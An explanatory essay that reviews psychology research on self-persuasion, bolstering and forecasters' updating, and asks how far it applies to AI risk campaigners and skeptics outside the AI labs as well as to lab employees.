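# Self-persuasion among AI risk advocates and AI skeptics outside the labs

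## What is self-persuasion, and who argues about AI risk from outside the labs?

Self-persuasion is a change in a person's belief that comes from arguing for a position, without new outside evidence. Psychologists have studied it since the 1950s, usually by having students speak or write in favour of something and then asking what they think of it. In discussions of AI, the idea comes up mostly as a complaint about insiders, the employees of companies that build frontier AI models. An employee who spends years telling journalists and recruits that the company is careful may become more confident of this than the facts warrant, and a listener who suspects this will give the employee's reassurance less weight.

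That listener will often turn to an outsider, someone who argues publicly about AI risk and does not work for such a company. Outsiders have no lab salary to protect, but many of the best-known ones have defended one position under their own names for years, and they have their own audiences and sometimes donors. If arguing for a view makes people surer of it, the effect should not depend on whether they work for a lab. It could equally inflate the confidence of a campaigner who wants AI development halted and a professor who calls the danger science fiction.

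### What self-persuasion is not

Self-persuasion changes what a speaker believes, so the speaker, unlike a liar, is sincere, and a listener who watches for signs of insincerity will not find any. Experimenters distinguish self-persuasion from lying by making false answers expensive. Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele describe one such experiment on the blog Imperfect Cognitions. Participants took an intelligence test and later had a chance to earn money by convincing evaluators that they had done well. One group knew about this chance in advance, while a control group did not. Everyone then bet on their own performance, so an inflated answer cost money. The group that expected to persuade evaluators was still more confident than the control group.

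In that experiment, expecting to persuade others was enough to produce self-persuasion. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, therefore use the term for any effect that the goal of persuading others has on a person's beliefs and attitudes, whether it arises while preparing the speech or giving it.

Self-persuasion is harder to separate from learning and conformity. *Attitude change* (Wood, 2000) describes a distinction that organised research on social influence for over forty years, between informational influence, where people accept what others tell them as evidence about reality, and normative influence, where they go along with what others expect of them. Someone who becomes more worried about AI after reading a new safety test of a model has learned something, while someone who becomes more worried because all their friends are worried has conformed. Self-persuasion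 can happen without new evidence or social influence.

Self-persuasion, learning and conformity overlap in practice. A person who prepares a case may learn true facts along the way, but if they looked only for facts that support their side, their confidence will rise more than the search justifies. Self-persuasion is also hard to separate from conformity. The classic definition of normative influence, which Wood quotes, counts "one's self" among the parties whose expectations a person may try to meet, so an advocate who stays consistent with their own past statements would fit it.

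Selection effects are a further complication, because people tend to choose roles that fit the views they already hold. A campaigner may therefore have been certain before starting to campaign. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning people a side. Nobody assigns sides in the AI debate, which is why the experiments matter here, even though they are only distantly related to AI risk.

### Why arguing might change the arguer's mind

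One explanation is biased search. People who prepare one side of a question collect arguments for that side, and later judge the question by the arguments they have collected. The psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King proposed something close to this in 1954. They had people improvise a speech for a view they disagreed with, and found that the speakers' private opinions moved further towards that view than the opinions of people who only listened. In a 1956 follow-up, they found that improvising also changed opinions more than reading out a prepared text. Janis and King attributed the effect to mental rehearsal and thinking up new arguments, but Festinger and Carlsmith, in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959), called their evidence for this "not altogether conclusive".

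Biased search cannot explain self-persuasion by itself. People who know they have looked at only one side could allow for that, and would then have no reason to become more confident. Schwardmann and colleagues found that competitive debaters' beliefs shifted partly because they had more arguments for one side than the other, and pointed out that the debaters must have failed to correct for this. It remains unclear whether people fail to correct because they do not notice the imbalance or because they would rather not notice it.

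An experiment in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player* (Greenwald, 1969) is more directly relevant to people who argue for what they already believe. Students at Ohio State University said whether they thought college education should be general or specialised, and then learned which side they would have to defend in an essay. They next judged whether ten statements, five for each side, were valid. Students who expected to defend their own view tended to accept the statements that supported it and reject the others, while students who expected to argue against their own view accepted about equal numbers from both sides. Greenwald then asked for their opinions again, without having them write the essay. On a scale from 0 to 20, where high scores favoured specialised education, students assigned to defend specialised education averaged 12.0 and those assigned to defend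 general education averaged 9.4.

Greenwald concluded that arguing the other side changes minds largely because it gets people to weigh opposing arguments fairly. He took one-sided judgement to be normal, so his comparison does not establish that preparing to defend one's own view makes a person more one-sided than before. But it suggests that a career advocate who has argued only for a pause, or only against one, has had little of the exercise that opened Greenwald's students to the other side.

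Dissonance is the most famous explanation. Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people feel discomfort when two things they know about themselves clash, for example "I believe X" and "I have just told someone that X is false". They cannot unsay the statement, so one way to reduce the discomfort is to change the belief. Festinger and Carlsmith treated the size of the dissonance as a function of D/(D + C). D is the sum of everything the person knows that clashes with the statement, and C is the sum of everything that fits with it, including any payment or threat that explains why they made it. A bigger payment raises C and lowers the fraction. The theory therefore predicts, against common sense, that someone paid a small sum to say something will come to believe it more than someone paid a large one.

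To test this, Festinger and Carlsmith had male students at Stanford spend an hour loading spools onto a tray and turning pegs by quarter turns. They then paid some of the students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant (in fact an assistant) that the work had been fun. Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know about the payments asked each student to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. With twenty students in each group, the average rating was −0.45 among those who had told no one anything, −0.05 among those paid $20, and +1.35 among those paid $1. The experimenters had also taped the conversations, and raters found the $1 students no more inventive or convincing than the $20 students, so better arguments are unlikely to explain the difference.

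Dissonance theory implies, oddly, that when people argue for a claim about AI that they doubt, an unpaid volunteer should be more likely to come to believe it than a well-paid insider. The insider can explain saying it by the salary, and the volunteer has no such excuse. This applies only when speakers say what they don't believe, and most public advocates, inside and outside the labs, presumably believe the core of what they say. For them, dissonance would come from smaller departures from their beliefs, such as dropping a doubt to fit a short interview or stating a guess as a certainty.

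Self-perception seems to fit sincere advocates better. The psychologist Daryl Bem argued that people often work out what they believe as an observer would, by noticing what they say and do. This requires no discomfort, but according to *An Attitude Strength and Self-Perception Framework*, the person's inner sense of their own view must be weak or ambiguous, and they must have acted freely.

Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977), in *Dissonance and Self-Perception*, proposed that self-perception theory explains attitude change when people endorse positions they find acceptable, even if they would not have chosen them, and that dissonance theory explains it when people endorse positions they reject. In their experiment, they gave some participants something external to blame for any discomfort. This stopped participants who had endorsed a position they rejected from changing their minds, as one would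 expect if discomfort had been driving the change, but participants who had endorsed an acceptable position still changed theirs. The experiment had only 48 participants across six conditions, so it is better as an illustration than as proof.

If the division holds, someone with vague worries about AI who gives a fiery speech for a pause may conclude from the speech that they are very worried. Someone who has been an advocate for twenty years already knows what they think and has less to infer from a speech. On this account, most of the drift would come early in a public career, and advocates would then mostly keep the views they had formed.

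### What has survived replication

The older experiments were small, and psychologists now distrust small experiments with large effects. For *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,898 students in 39 laboratories and had most of them write in favour of an unpopular university policy, usually higher tuition fees. Reminding students that they were free to refuse, which dissonance researchers had long considered essential, made no difference to their attitudes (d = −0.03, where d measures a gap in standard deviations). But students who argued for the policy ended up more favourable to it than students who wrote on a neutral subject (d = 0.26).

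The effect is real but modest. On a nine-point scale, the first group averaged 2.6 and the neutral group 2.1, so the typical essayist still disliked the policy. The replication's model, a 1983 experiment with ten people in each group, produced an effect of d = 2.40.

Researchers disagree about which explanation this result supports. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, both dissonance researchers, objected that the students who were told to write had still felt fairly free, so the comparison was too weak to reveal an effect of choice. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, replied that nine earlier studies had reported even higher feelings of freedom in the equivalent group and had still claimed support for the theory. They agreed that their result does not disprove dissonance. The students who argued for the policy did report more discomfort and inner conflict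 than the neutral writers, which a pure self-perception account would not predict. But among those who had freely agreed to argue for it, the students who felt more discomfort were less favourable to the policy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people change their minds to escape discomfort. Vaidis and colleagues accept that the students may simply have persuaded themselves by thinking of reasons.

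For judging AI advocates, the finding that arguing by itself moves opinion a little matters more than the cause. It is much less certain how well a result from students typing for five minutes about tuition fees applies to people who have argued on podcasts for a decade. The students argued against their own view, once, and no one would hold them to it. Vaidis and colleagues avoided using an essay in favour of the student's own view as their comparison, because writing one may strengthen that view. Such an essay is much closer to what public advocates do all year.

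### Who the outsiders are

Pause campaigners work to halt or suspend frontier AI development. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in 2023, and Holly Elmore set up its American counterpart, PauseAI US. Campaigners share this goal but may disagree about how likely catastrophe is. One may think it nearly certain, while another may put the chance at one in twenty and believe nobody has the right to take that risk.

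Other commentators are known mainly for a forecast. People in the field use "P(doom)" for a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and some people outside the labs put theirs very high. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also want development stopped, so they overlap with the pause campaigners. A public commitment is a position that people can't abandon without others noticing and without some loss to themselves, and it is hard to imagine a stronger one than that title.

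Risk skeptics think catastrophe from AI is very unlikely. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued this in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He expects AI to become enormously powerful but sees no reason it would turn against people. Defining "outsider" by employment alone has limits, since no lab employs Andreessen but his firm invests in AI companies.

Capability skeptics hold that current AI methods are much weaker, or will stall much sooner, than their makers say. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued this about neural networks for decades, and the linguist Emily Bender, co-author of *The AI Con* (2025), is an even harsher critic. Both worry about harm from AI, so it is a mistake to group them with Andreessen as "skeptics", as people often do. Marcus signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and he has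 pressed for regulation partly because he fears mass disinformation. Bender writes about surveillance and the exploitation of workers. A capability skeptic can be alarmed about AI because companies and governments rely on systems that do not work as advertised.

Because of this difference, different events should change Marcus's and Andreessen's minds. If an AI system does something Marcus thought was out of reach, that is evidence against his position but not Andreessen's, since Andreessen expected such advances. A system that worked against its operators, with serious consequences, would be evidence mainly against Andreessen's position.

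Some people have argued about AI risk from both inside and outside AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the following year and became a prominent critic of the race to build more capable systems. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, moved in the other direction and joined Anthropic in 2025. Yann LeCun dismissed talk of catastrophe for years as Meta's chief AI scientist, then left at the end of 2025 to build a company around a different approach to AI. These moves are poor natural experiments on how an employer affects a person's views, because people seldom change sides at random. Someone who quits a lab to give a warning, for example, already believed it before leaving.

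## Do skilled advocates come to believe the side they argue?

Competitive debating offers a cleaner test of self-persuasion than an advocate's career. Debaters are practised at persuasion and want to win, but chance decides which side they defend. Schwardmann and colleagues ran their experiments at four international tournaments, two in Munich and Rotterdam in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021. Across the four, 473 debaters from 58 countries filled in 4,854 surveys about 19 motions.

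At these tournaments, two teams of two argue for the motion and two argue against it. Teams learn the motion and their side 15 minutes before the debate, and they are not allowed to research the subject. The motions concerned current political questions, such as whether states should pay for geoengineering instead of trying to limit climate change, and whether to break up technology companies that own both a platform and products on it. The average debater was about 21 and had been debating for more than two years.

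The random draw puts supporters and opponents of geoengineering, for example, on both sides in similar numbers, so a difference in beliefs between the sides after preparation should not simply reflect earlier beliefs. The researchers checked this with a survey at the start of each tournament and found that the two groups had the same average beliefs. Debaters also know that the draw is random, so they have no reason to take their side as a hint about which side is right.

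### Three measures of belief

Debaters answered the main survey after they had prepared and just before they spoke. It measured their beliefs in three ways.

- **Factual beliefs.** Debaters said how likely it was that certain statements were true, where each statement would help one side. For a motion regretting the EU's introduction of free movement, one statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for the UK in the Schengen Area, Europe's zone without border checks.
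- **Confidence in the side.** Debaters estimated the chance that the side in favour would win most of the other debates on the same motion. They left out their own debate, so the answer reflects how strong they thought the case was, and not how well they expected to speak.
- **Money given to charities.** Debaters divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one whose work fitted one side of the motion. For the free movement motion, this was a group that helps EU citizens use their right to move.

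A debater might exaggerate on a survey out of loyalty to their team, so the researchers paid for accuracy on the first two measures. Suppose a debater reports a probability *r*, from 0 to 100, that a statement is true. Let *R* be 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The debater then wins a prize with probability

1 − (*R* − *r*/100)²

Someone who believes there is a 60% chance that the statement is true does best by reporting 60. They then win with probability 0.84 if it is true and 0.64 if it is false, so by their own estimate their overall chance of winning is 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.76. If they report 80 instead, they win with probability 0.96 if it is true but only 0.36 if it is false, and their overall chance falls to 0.72. In general, reporting *q* while believing *p* (both as fractions of 1) lowers that chance by (*q* − *p*)².

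Because of the squaring, large exaggerations are expensive but small ones cost almost nothing. Someone who exaggerates an answer by 4 percentage points lowers their chance of winning a €50 prize by 0.16 percentage points, which is worth about 8 cents. The payments therefore do not rule out slight deliberate exaggeration, so we need other evidence as well to show that the debaters' beliefs really shifted.

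### What the debaters came to believe

Fifteen minutes of preparation made the two sides diverge in their factual beliefs and their confidence. The table shows the difference in scores between those arguing for a motion and those arguing against it, where a higher score favours the motion.

| Measure | Gap before the debate | Same gap in standard deviations | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
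| Factual beliefs (0 to 100) | 7.2 points | 0.26 | 5.1 points |
| Confidence in the side (0 to 100) | 5.9 points | 0.23 | 7.9 points (online only) |
| Money for charities (nine steps) | 0.10 steps | 0.05 | 0.20 steps |

The evidence on donations is weak. Before the debate, the gap in donations between the two sides was too small to distinguish from chance. In a 2019 working paper on the two in-person tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues reported that debaters became more willing to give to causes on their side, but the effect disappeared when the tournaments moved online. The researchers suspect that online debaters rushed the donation question, which came last and was the most complicated. It is also possible that preparing a case changes what people think is true more easily than what they will give money to.

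Hearing an hour of the other side's best arguments in the debate did not clearly bring the two sides back together. The factual gap narrowed slightly and the gap in confidence widened slightly (from about 7 points to 8 among online debaters, who answered that question both times), but neither change was statistically significant. The study had a 79% chance of detecting a halving of the factual gap, so it could have missed a modest narrowing.

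Debaters did take in their opponents' arguments. After the debate, online debaters could name an average of 3.5 arguments for the other side, up from 2.8. Political differences in their factual beliefs also shrank. Before the debate, those whose politics fitted the motion were 4.6 points more inclined to believe the facts that favoured it, and afterwards the difference was 1.4 points. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the debate softened political disagreement because everyone was defending their assigned side rather than their own politics.

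The debaters also reported more of the other side's arguments, which makes it less likely that they were deliberately slanting their answers. If they had been exaggerating out of loyalty, they would have had reason to play those arguments down. In the online tournaments, the researchers asked about the facts again on the second day, after at least one debate on an unrelated motion. The gap was still 80% as large as it had been just after the debates, even though the debaters no longer had anything to win by taking that side.

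Larger prizes for accuracy made no clear difference. In the online tournaments, the researchers randomly set the prize for each question at either €5 or €50. The factual gap was about the same for both prizes. The gap in confidence was about 9 points with the small prize and 5 with the large one, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

### How large is the effect?

Suppose a group's estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe average 30%, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the estimates spread around their average) of 20 percentage points. If half the group, chosen by lot, prepared a case that the danger is serious and the other half prepared the opposite case, an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation would leave the two halves' averages about 5 points apart, at roughly 32.5% and 27.5%.

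The difference is real but far too small to explain why some people put the risk at 90% and others at 1%. Most of that disagreement must come from other sources, such as different evidence, different assumptions, or self-persuasion built up over years, which no tournament can measure.

The effect is also smaller than earlier laboratory work suggested. Schwardmann and colleagues collected seven comparable studies, with an average effect of 0.87 standard deviations. Their own average across the three measures was 0.18, about 21% as large. Leaving out the donations raises that to about 28%. They suspect the earlier effects were larger because journals prefer to publish striking results and laboratory researchers pick topics on which beliefs move easily. When other researchers repeated one of the laboratory studies, on bargaining over a fictitious lawsuit, they found about half the original effect.

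The debaters' figure is the distance between two groups arguing opposite sides, so each side probably moved by only about half of it. The student essayists in the large replication of the dissonance experiments shifted by a similar 0.26 standard deviations, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The essayists' shift was measured against people who had not argued for any position.

The gaps varied widely from motion to motion. On a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the gap in factual beliefs was more than three times the average, and on a few motions it was zero or slightly reversed. Motions that produced large gaps in factual beliefs were no more likely than others to produce large gaps in confidence. Nobody knows where AI risk would fall in this range. This is a guess, but it could plausibly be near the top, since few people can check the important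 claims for themselves.

### Do experience and awareness help?

Many people who argue about AI have far more practice than a student debater, so it matters whether practice protects against self-persuasion. It seemed to help with facts, where the gap was about 10 points among debaters with less than the median years of experience and about 4 points among the others. But the gap in confidence was about 6 points in both groups. Debaters who had often reached the later rounds of tournaments were also less biased about facts, but no less biased about the strength of their side.

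The researchers could not assign experience at random, so the more experienced debaters may have differed in other ways. If the pattern does hold for public advocates, veterans could be fairly reliable on the facts and still overestimate how strongly those facts support their conclusion. A listener would not detect that error by checking their factual claims.

Experienced debaters apparently know that debaters come to believe their own cases, but this knowledge does not prevent it. The researchers asked the adjudicators, who were mostly seasoned debaters themselves, to predict how the two sides would answer in the online tournaments. They predicted a factual gap of 10.5 points, when the actual gap was 7.8, and a confidence gap of 7.7, which was close to the actual 7.2. They also had some success predicting which motions would produce larger gaps. The study did not ask debaters to predict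 their own bias, and people may find bias easier to see in others. Still, an AI commentator who says they are well aware of motivated reasoning (weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants) has not given much reason to think they avoid it.

Having more arguments for one side explains only part of the shift. Debaters prepared almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and the researchers estimate that this imbalance produced 44% of the shift in confidence but only 14% of the shift in factual beliefs. The rest has no agreed explanation. Debaters may come to believe their side because sincere belief makes people more convincing. Those whose beliefs happened to fit their assigned side received slightly better scores from the adjudicators, but the difference was small and the statistical evidence for it was weak.

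### Defending a view one has already stated

Debaters learn which side to take and then prepare, whereas public advocates have usually already told people what they think and must now answer for it. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested whether people reason differently when they have stated a view before having to justify it.

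Researchers asked 325 people to write down their thoughts on affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and the death penalty, and to mark their position on each issue on rating scales. Half wrote their thoughts first, and half marked their positions first. Some believed that everything would stay confidential. Others expected to justify their positions to a liberal participant, a conservative participant, or one whose views they didn't know.

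Two coders then scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity. A thought scored 1 if it raised only one consideration, for example that the death penalty is barbaric because killing is wrong. It scored 3 if it recognised competing considerations, such as the horror of some crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person. It scored 5 if it also explained how they fit together, for example by saying when one should outweigh the other. The average scores were as follows.

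| Expected listener | Thoughts written before stating a position | Thoughts written after stating a position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People thought in the most complex way when they had not yet taken a position and expected to face someone whose views they did not know. They seem to have anticipated objections from both sides. People who had already taken a position and expected to defend it had simpler thoughts, which mostly supported what they had said. Psychologists call it bolstering when people produce more reasons for a position they have already stated instead of reconsidering it.

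Tetlock and colleagues found that stating a position simplified people's thinking only when they also expected to justify it. Among participants who expected to answer to nobody, it made no difference whether they stated their position before or after writing their thoughts, although the researchers had predicted that commitment would simplify thinking even in private. This suggests that giving a P(doom) on a podcast, and expecting questions about it next week, is more likely to narrow someone's thinking than writing the number in a private notebook.

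All the averages were low on the seven-point scale, so the study compares one-sided thoughts with slightly less one-sided ones. More complex thinking is also not necessarily more accurate, and the researchers did not measure whether the bolsterers became more confident. They found that people in this position generate mostly supporting arguments, and the debating study suggests that having mostly supporting arguments raises confidence. It is reasonable to combine these findings, but no single experiment has followed the same people through both steps.

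Participants also tended to move their stated positions towards the listener's views, but only when they had written down their thoughts first. In an interview with the journalist Beck (2017), Tetlock compared some of these shifts to an elastic band, because people return to their old view once the audience has gone. Bolstering may be a more lasting problem because it gives people reasons they can reuse.

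Scrutiny can improve people's reasoning or make it worse. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, list studies in which having to justify a judgment made people's probability estimates better calibrated and made them attend more to evidence against their hypotheses. In other studies they list, it made people more defensive and more willing to keep putting money into losing investments. Timing may explain some of this difference, because scrutiny seems to help people who are still making up their minds and can backfire on those who already have a position to defend. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a skeptical board. Hostile questioning could likewise make an AI advocate with a well-known position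 more committed to it.

### What experts say when their forecasts fail

Someone who bolsters a position can still be forced to reconsider when events go against it. Tetlock studied how often this happens in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which examines forecasts by people who comment on politics and economics for a living. The economist Jason Collins writes in *21 Expert Political judgment* that Tetlock spent almost 20 years asking experts to divide ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and then waiting to see what happened. He gathered more than 80,000 forecasts, according to The National Interest's *Outfoxing the Pundits*. The experts were badly overconfident. Tetlock says in a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that events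 they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time.

How the experts responded to being wrong is more important for judging advocates. Tetlock compared their changes of mind with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how much new evidence should change a belief. Applying it requires knowing how confident an expert was in their general view of the situation, and how likely they thought an event was if that view was right and if a rival view was right.

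Suppose an expert is 80% confident in their own view. They say that an event has a 20% chance of happening if they are right and a 60% chance if their rivals are right. Then it happens. By Bayes' rule, their confidence should become

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.16 / 0.28 ≈ 57%

The expert should therefore be much less confident, by about 23 points, but should still favour their own view, since one surprise does not refute it.

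Tetlock's experts changed their beliefs in the right direction on average, but not by enough. He divided them into "foxes", who draw on many ideas and qualify their claims, and "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea. In Collins's summary, foxes made about 59% of the change that Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs made about 19%. In the example, a typical hedgehog would end up at about 76%, barely below the starting point, and a typical fox at about 66%. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins also notes that hedgehogs moved the wrong way in some exercises, becoming more confident after being wrong.

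Experts gave various reasons for not changing their minds when their predictions failed. A chapter-by-chapter summary by the investment research firm CXO Advisory lists three that Tetlock catalogued: the prediction was wrong only on timing, it was almost right, or the expert had bad luck. Tetlock's book chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* also examines these defences, following experts as events confirm or contradict their forecasts. Both camps in the AI debate could use them. Someone who predicted a disaster by a certain year could say that it is merely late, and someone who said that a method would never work could say that it only just worked, or that it needed help.

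Such defences are sometimes correct, since some things do happen late, and an event given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. But if the timing was always very uncertain, the expert should not have been confident about a date. If a small accident could have changed the outcome, the expert should have given more weight to the other outcomes in advance. A forecaster who uses these defences fairly would also apply them to successes, and admit that some correct predictions were nearly wrong. One excuse means little, but nobody is unlucky every time, so a long run of excuses protecting the same belief is evidence that the forecaster was too confident.

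Faulty memory makes the problem worse. Collins recounts that many of Tetlock's experts remembered giving higher probabilities to what later happened than they actually had. An expert who misremembers a forecast this way doesn't notice that it was wrong, and so doesn't try to explain why. This is one reason to prefer dated, numerical forecasts to an advocate's own account of their record.

Tetlock did not assign experts to be hedgehogs, so his results do not show that arguing in public made them stubborn. Selection could produce the same pattern. According to CXO Advisory, Tetlock observed that the media tend to seek out decisive, flamboyant hedgehogs over more equivocal foxes. If this is also true of AI coverage, the best-known advocates on each side would be unusually slow to change their minds even if arguing in public had no effect on them.

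### From an hour of debate to a career

None of the debaters chose their side, argued for it for more than about an hour, or built a career on it. They might well defend the opposite view at another tournament without being called hypocrites. A person who has spent years warning about AI, or dismissing the warnings, chose that position and would lose something by giving it up. Schwardmann and colleagues leave open the effect of long-term persuasion goals, such as those that come with belonging to a group or party.

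The effect on career advocates is probably larger, for several reasons. They argue the same side again and again, and the debating study suggests that repeated defence keeps a belief from softening. They also bolster their views, which debaters have less reason to do because no one expects them to stand by an assigned side after the round. Finally, advocates already know their side when they read new evidence, such as a report on AI risk, like some of the negotiators in the laboratory study of a fictitious lawsuit. Pairs who knew their roles before reading the case disagreed much more about a fair settlement than pairs who learned their roles afterwards. The difference was 1.1 standard deviations in the original study and 0.65 in the replication, both far larger than the debaters' shift.

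Some evidence from working life also suggests that people come to believe in what they sell. Schwardmann and colleagues cite research finding that financial advisers put their own money into the poorly performing funds they earn commissions for selling. They also mention that mortgage providers' sales staff did worse on their own property investments than other staff around the 2007–08 financial crisis. People who only pretended to believe in what they sold would presumably have invested elsewhere. But these people weren't randomly assigned to their jobs, and enthusiasts for a product may be more likely to go into selling it.

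There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. Someone who already puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% can raise that estimate by at most 5 points, and a skeptic at 1% can barely lower theirs. Both already know most of the arguments for their side, so another speech adds few new ones. The debaters' shift also can't repeat in full with every speech, because 20 repetitions of a 5-point gap would put the two sides 100 points apart. The effect must taper off, perhaps within months. Some campaigners also say they can keep their public role separate from their private judgment. They may be right, but debaters' beliefs shifted even though they knew their side was only a role.

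The limit on percentage points can be misleading, though. A move from 95% to 99% is only 4 points, but it raises the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. By Bayes' rule, contrary evidence would then have to be about five times as strong to bring the person down to any given level of doubt. An advocate's stated probability could therefore hardly move for a decade while their belief became much harder to change. A survey like the one debaters filled in would barely detect this. It would show up when something happened that the advocate had said was unlikely, and they had to decide how much to concede.

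## Which pressures on lab employees also act on outsiders?

Unlike a debater at a tournament, a lab employee who argues that the company is careful draws its salary, works among people who mostly agree, and often owns its shares. People who distrust insiders usually do so as much because of these circumstances as because of the arguing itself. Outsiders work under several of the same circumstances.

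The table compares seven conditions that could make self-persuasion stronger or harder to undo. It describes a typical member of each group, and some people fit it badly.

| Condition | Lab employee | Campaigner or commentator who warns of catastrophe | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice of role | Yes | Yes, sometimes at the cost of better pay | Yes, often alongside another career |
| Publicity | Low for most staff, high for executives | High | High |
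| Repetition | Mostly inside the company | Constant, before new audiences | Constant, before new audiences |
| Income | Salary and shares | Donations, grants, books, sponsored videos, or nothing | University salary, books, newsletters, and for some, investments in AI |
| Colleagues who agree | Most of them | Most of them, and often friends too | Varies, often a looser network |
| Cost of reversal | Perhaps the job and future shares, but a quiet exit is possible | Reputation, donors, perhaps the whole role | Reputation and followers, but seldom the main job |
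| Contact with disconfirming evidence | Early and close | Mostly through what labs publish | Mostly through public models and papers |

### Where lab employees are under more pressure

Equity is the clearest difference between lab employees and outsiders. If governments halted frontier development, an engineer with most of their savings in lab shares could lose a fortune. A campaigner who turned out to be wrong about the danger would lose no comparable sum. Shares also give their owner a reason to hope that the company's case is sound, because they gain value if the company does well. The $20 that Festinger and Carlsmith paid students to say dull tasks were fun did not depend on whether the tasks were fun, so it explained the lie without giving the students a reason to want it to be true.

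Confidentiality terms limit what employees may say, sometimes even after they leave. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused, as Kokotajlo did, risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the journalist Kelsey Piper reported it in Vox. Secrecy also prevents employees from discussing unreleased models with outside critics, whose objections might correct them. But employees who say nothing in public avoid the public commitment that leads people to bolster their views.

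Managers at AI labs influence promotions and can move employees to other projects. Managers at campaign groups have the same power over their staff. A commentator with a newsletter has no manager, although subscribers can cancel.

### Where outsiders may be under more

Few people know what a particular engineer at Google DeepMind thinks about human extinction, so that engineer can change their mind and switch teams or jobs without attracting press coverage. Executives are an exception because they often defend their companies in interviews. A commentator known for a single thesis is in the same position as executives, but has no product or staff to be known for instead.

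Changing their minds is probably hardest for people whose only role is to argue for one side. A full-time organiser for a pause in AI development who comes to think a pause unnecessary no longer has a job to do. An engineer who stops trusting a lab is still an engineer, and Bender would still be a linguist if she decided that language models work better than she had thought.

Nearly everyone in this debate, inside or outside the labs, chose their work, but some outsiders gave up more for it. In *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, the organiser of a programme for video creators recalls turning down a six-figure consulting job after reading *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development quickly gets out of hand. Dissonance theory implies that such a sacrifice makes later doubts more uncomfortable, because only the cause can justify the sacrifice. But the organiser was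 convinced before giving up the job, so the example also illustrates a selection effect.

Pressure to agree with colleagues can push outsiders in more than one direction, because parts of the safety movement overlap with the labs. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the movement's most influential donors, were early investors in Anthropic. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research and warns the public about extinction, used to work at Anthropic. Kokotajlo told the newspaper that many people in the movement risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them. Pressure to conform would make these people's views milder.

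Insiders see more of the new evidence than outsiders do. They use models before the public does and can read test results that the company never releases. Outsiders mostly work with what the labs publish. At an event for creators in Berkeley, Ladish and other speakers suggested looking for video ideas in research papers, including papers by companies they want governments to regulate.

Better access helps only people who weigh what they see fairly, and it helps more with some questions than others. Someone who doubts AI's current abilities can test them on a public model, but no test available today can settle whether a future system will kill everyone. People who expect catastrophe and people who dismiss it can therefore both go years without seeing a result that forces them to reconsider.

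### Ng and Bengio on each other's side

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and now runs the online course company DeepLearning.AI, has described how alarm about AI might reinforce itself. His Halloween letter in The Batch, *The Psychology of AI Doom*, begins with the incentives for raising alarm. Large companies can use safety fears to push for rules that burden their competitors, and founders can impress investors with a technology supposedly powerful enough to destroy the world. Frightening claims also attract attention, let people pose as saviours, and create demand for businesses that help others comply with new rules.

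Ng says he has seen people make mild statements about AI's dangers, receive attention or praise, and become more alarmist over time. He says "commitment and consistency bias" then keeps some of them going, because they feel obliged to stay in line with what they said before.

Many of these incentives apply to companies, founders and legislators rather than to independent campaigners. The desire for attention and the pressure to stay consistent with earlier statements clearly apply outside the labs too, and the second fits the research on bolstering. The evidence for escalation is weaker, because Ng names nobody and relies on his own impressions. AI systems also improved enormously while these people were growing more worried, so some of them may have been responding to that progress. Separating the two explanations would require dated statements from many commentators, including people who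 received plenty of attention and stayed moderate.

Ng writes that any particular person's motives are "hard to guess", and that he usually argues about the effects of a policy instead. He also declares his allegiance to the AI community and to open-source software, which anyone can use and modify.

His mechanism doesn't require a frightening message. Someone who posts a mild doubt about a chatbot and is praised for countering the hype has the same encouragement to post a harsher one. An investor who predicts that AI will make everyone richer can expect praise from founders and other investors, and will look inconsistent if they later sound worried.

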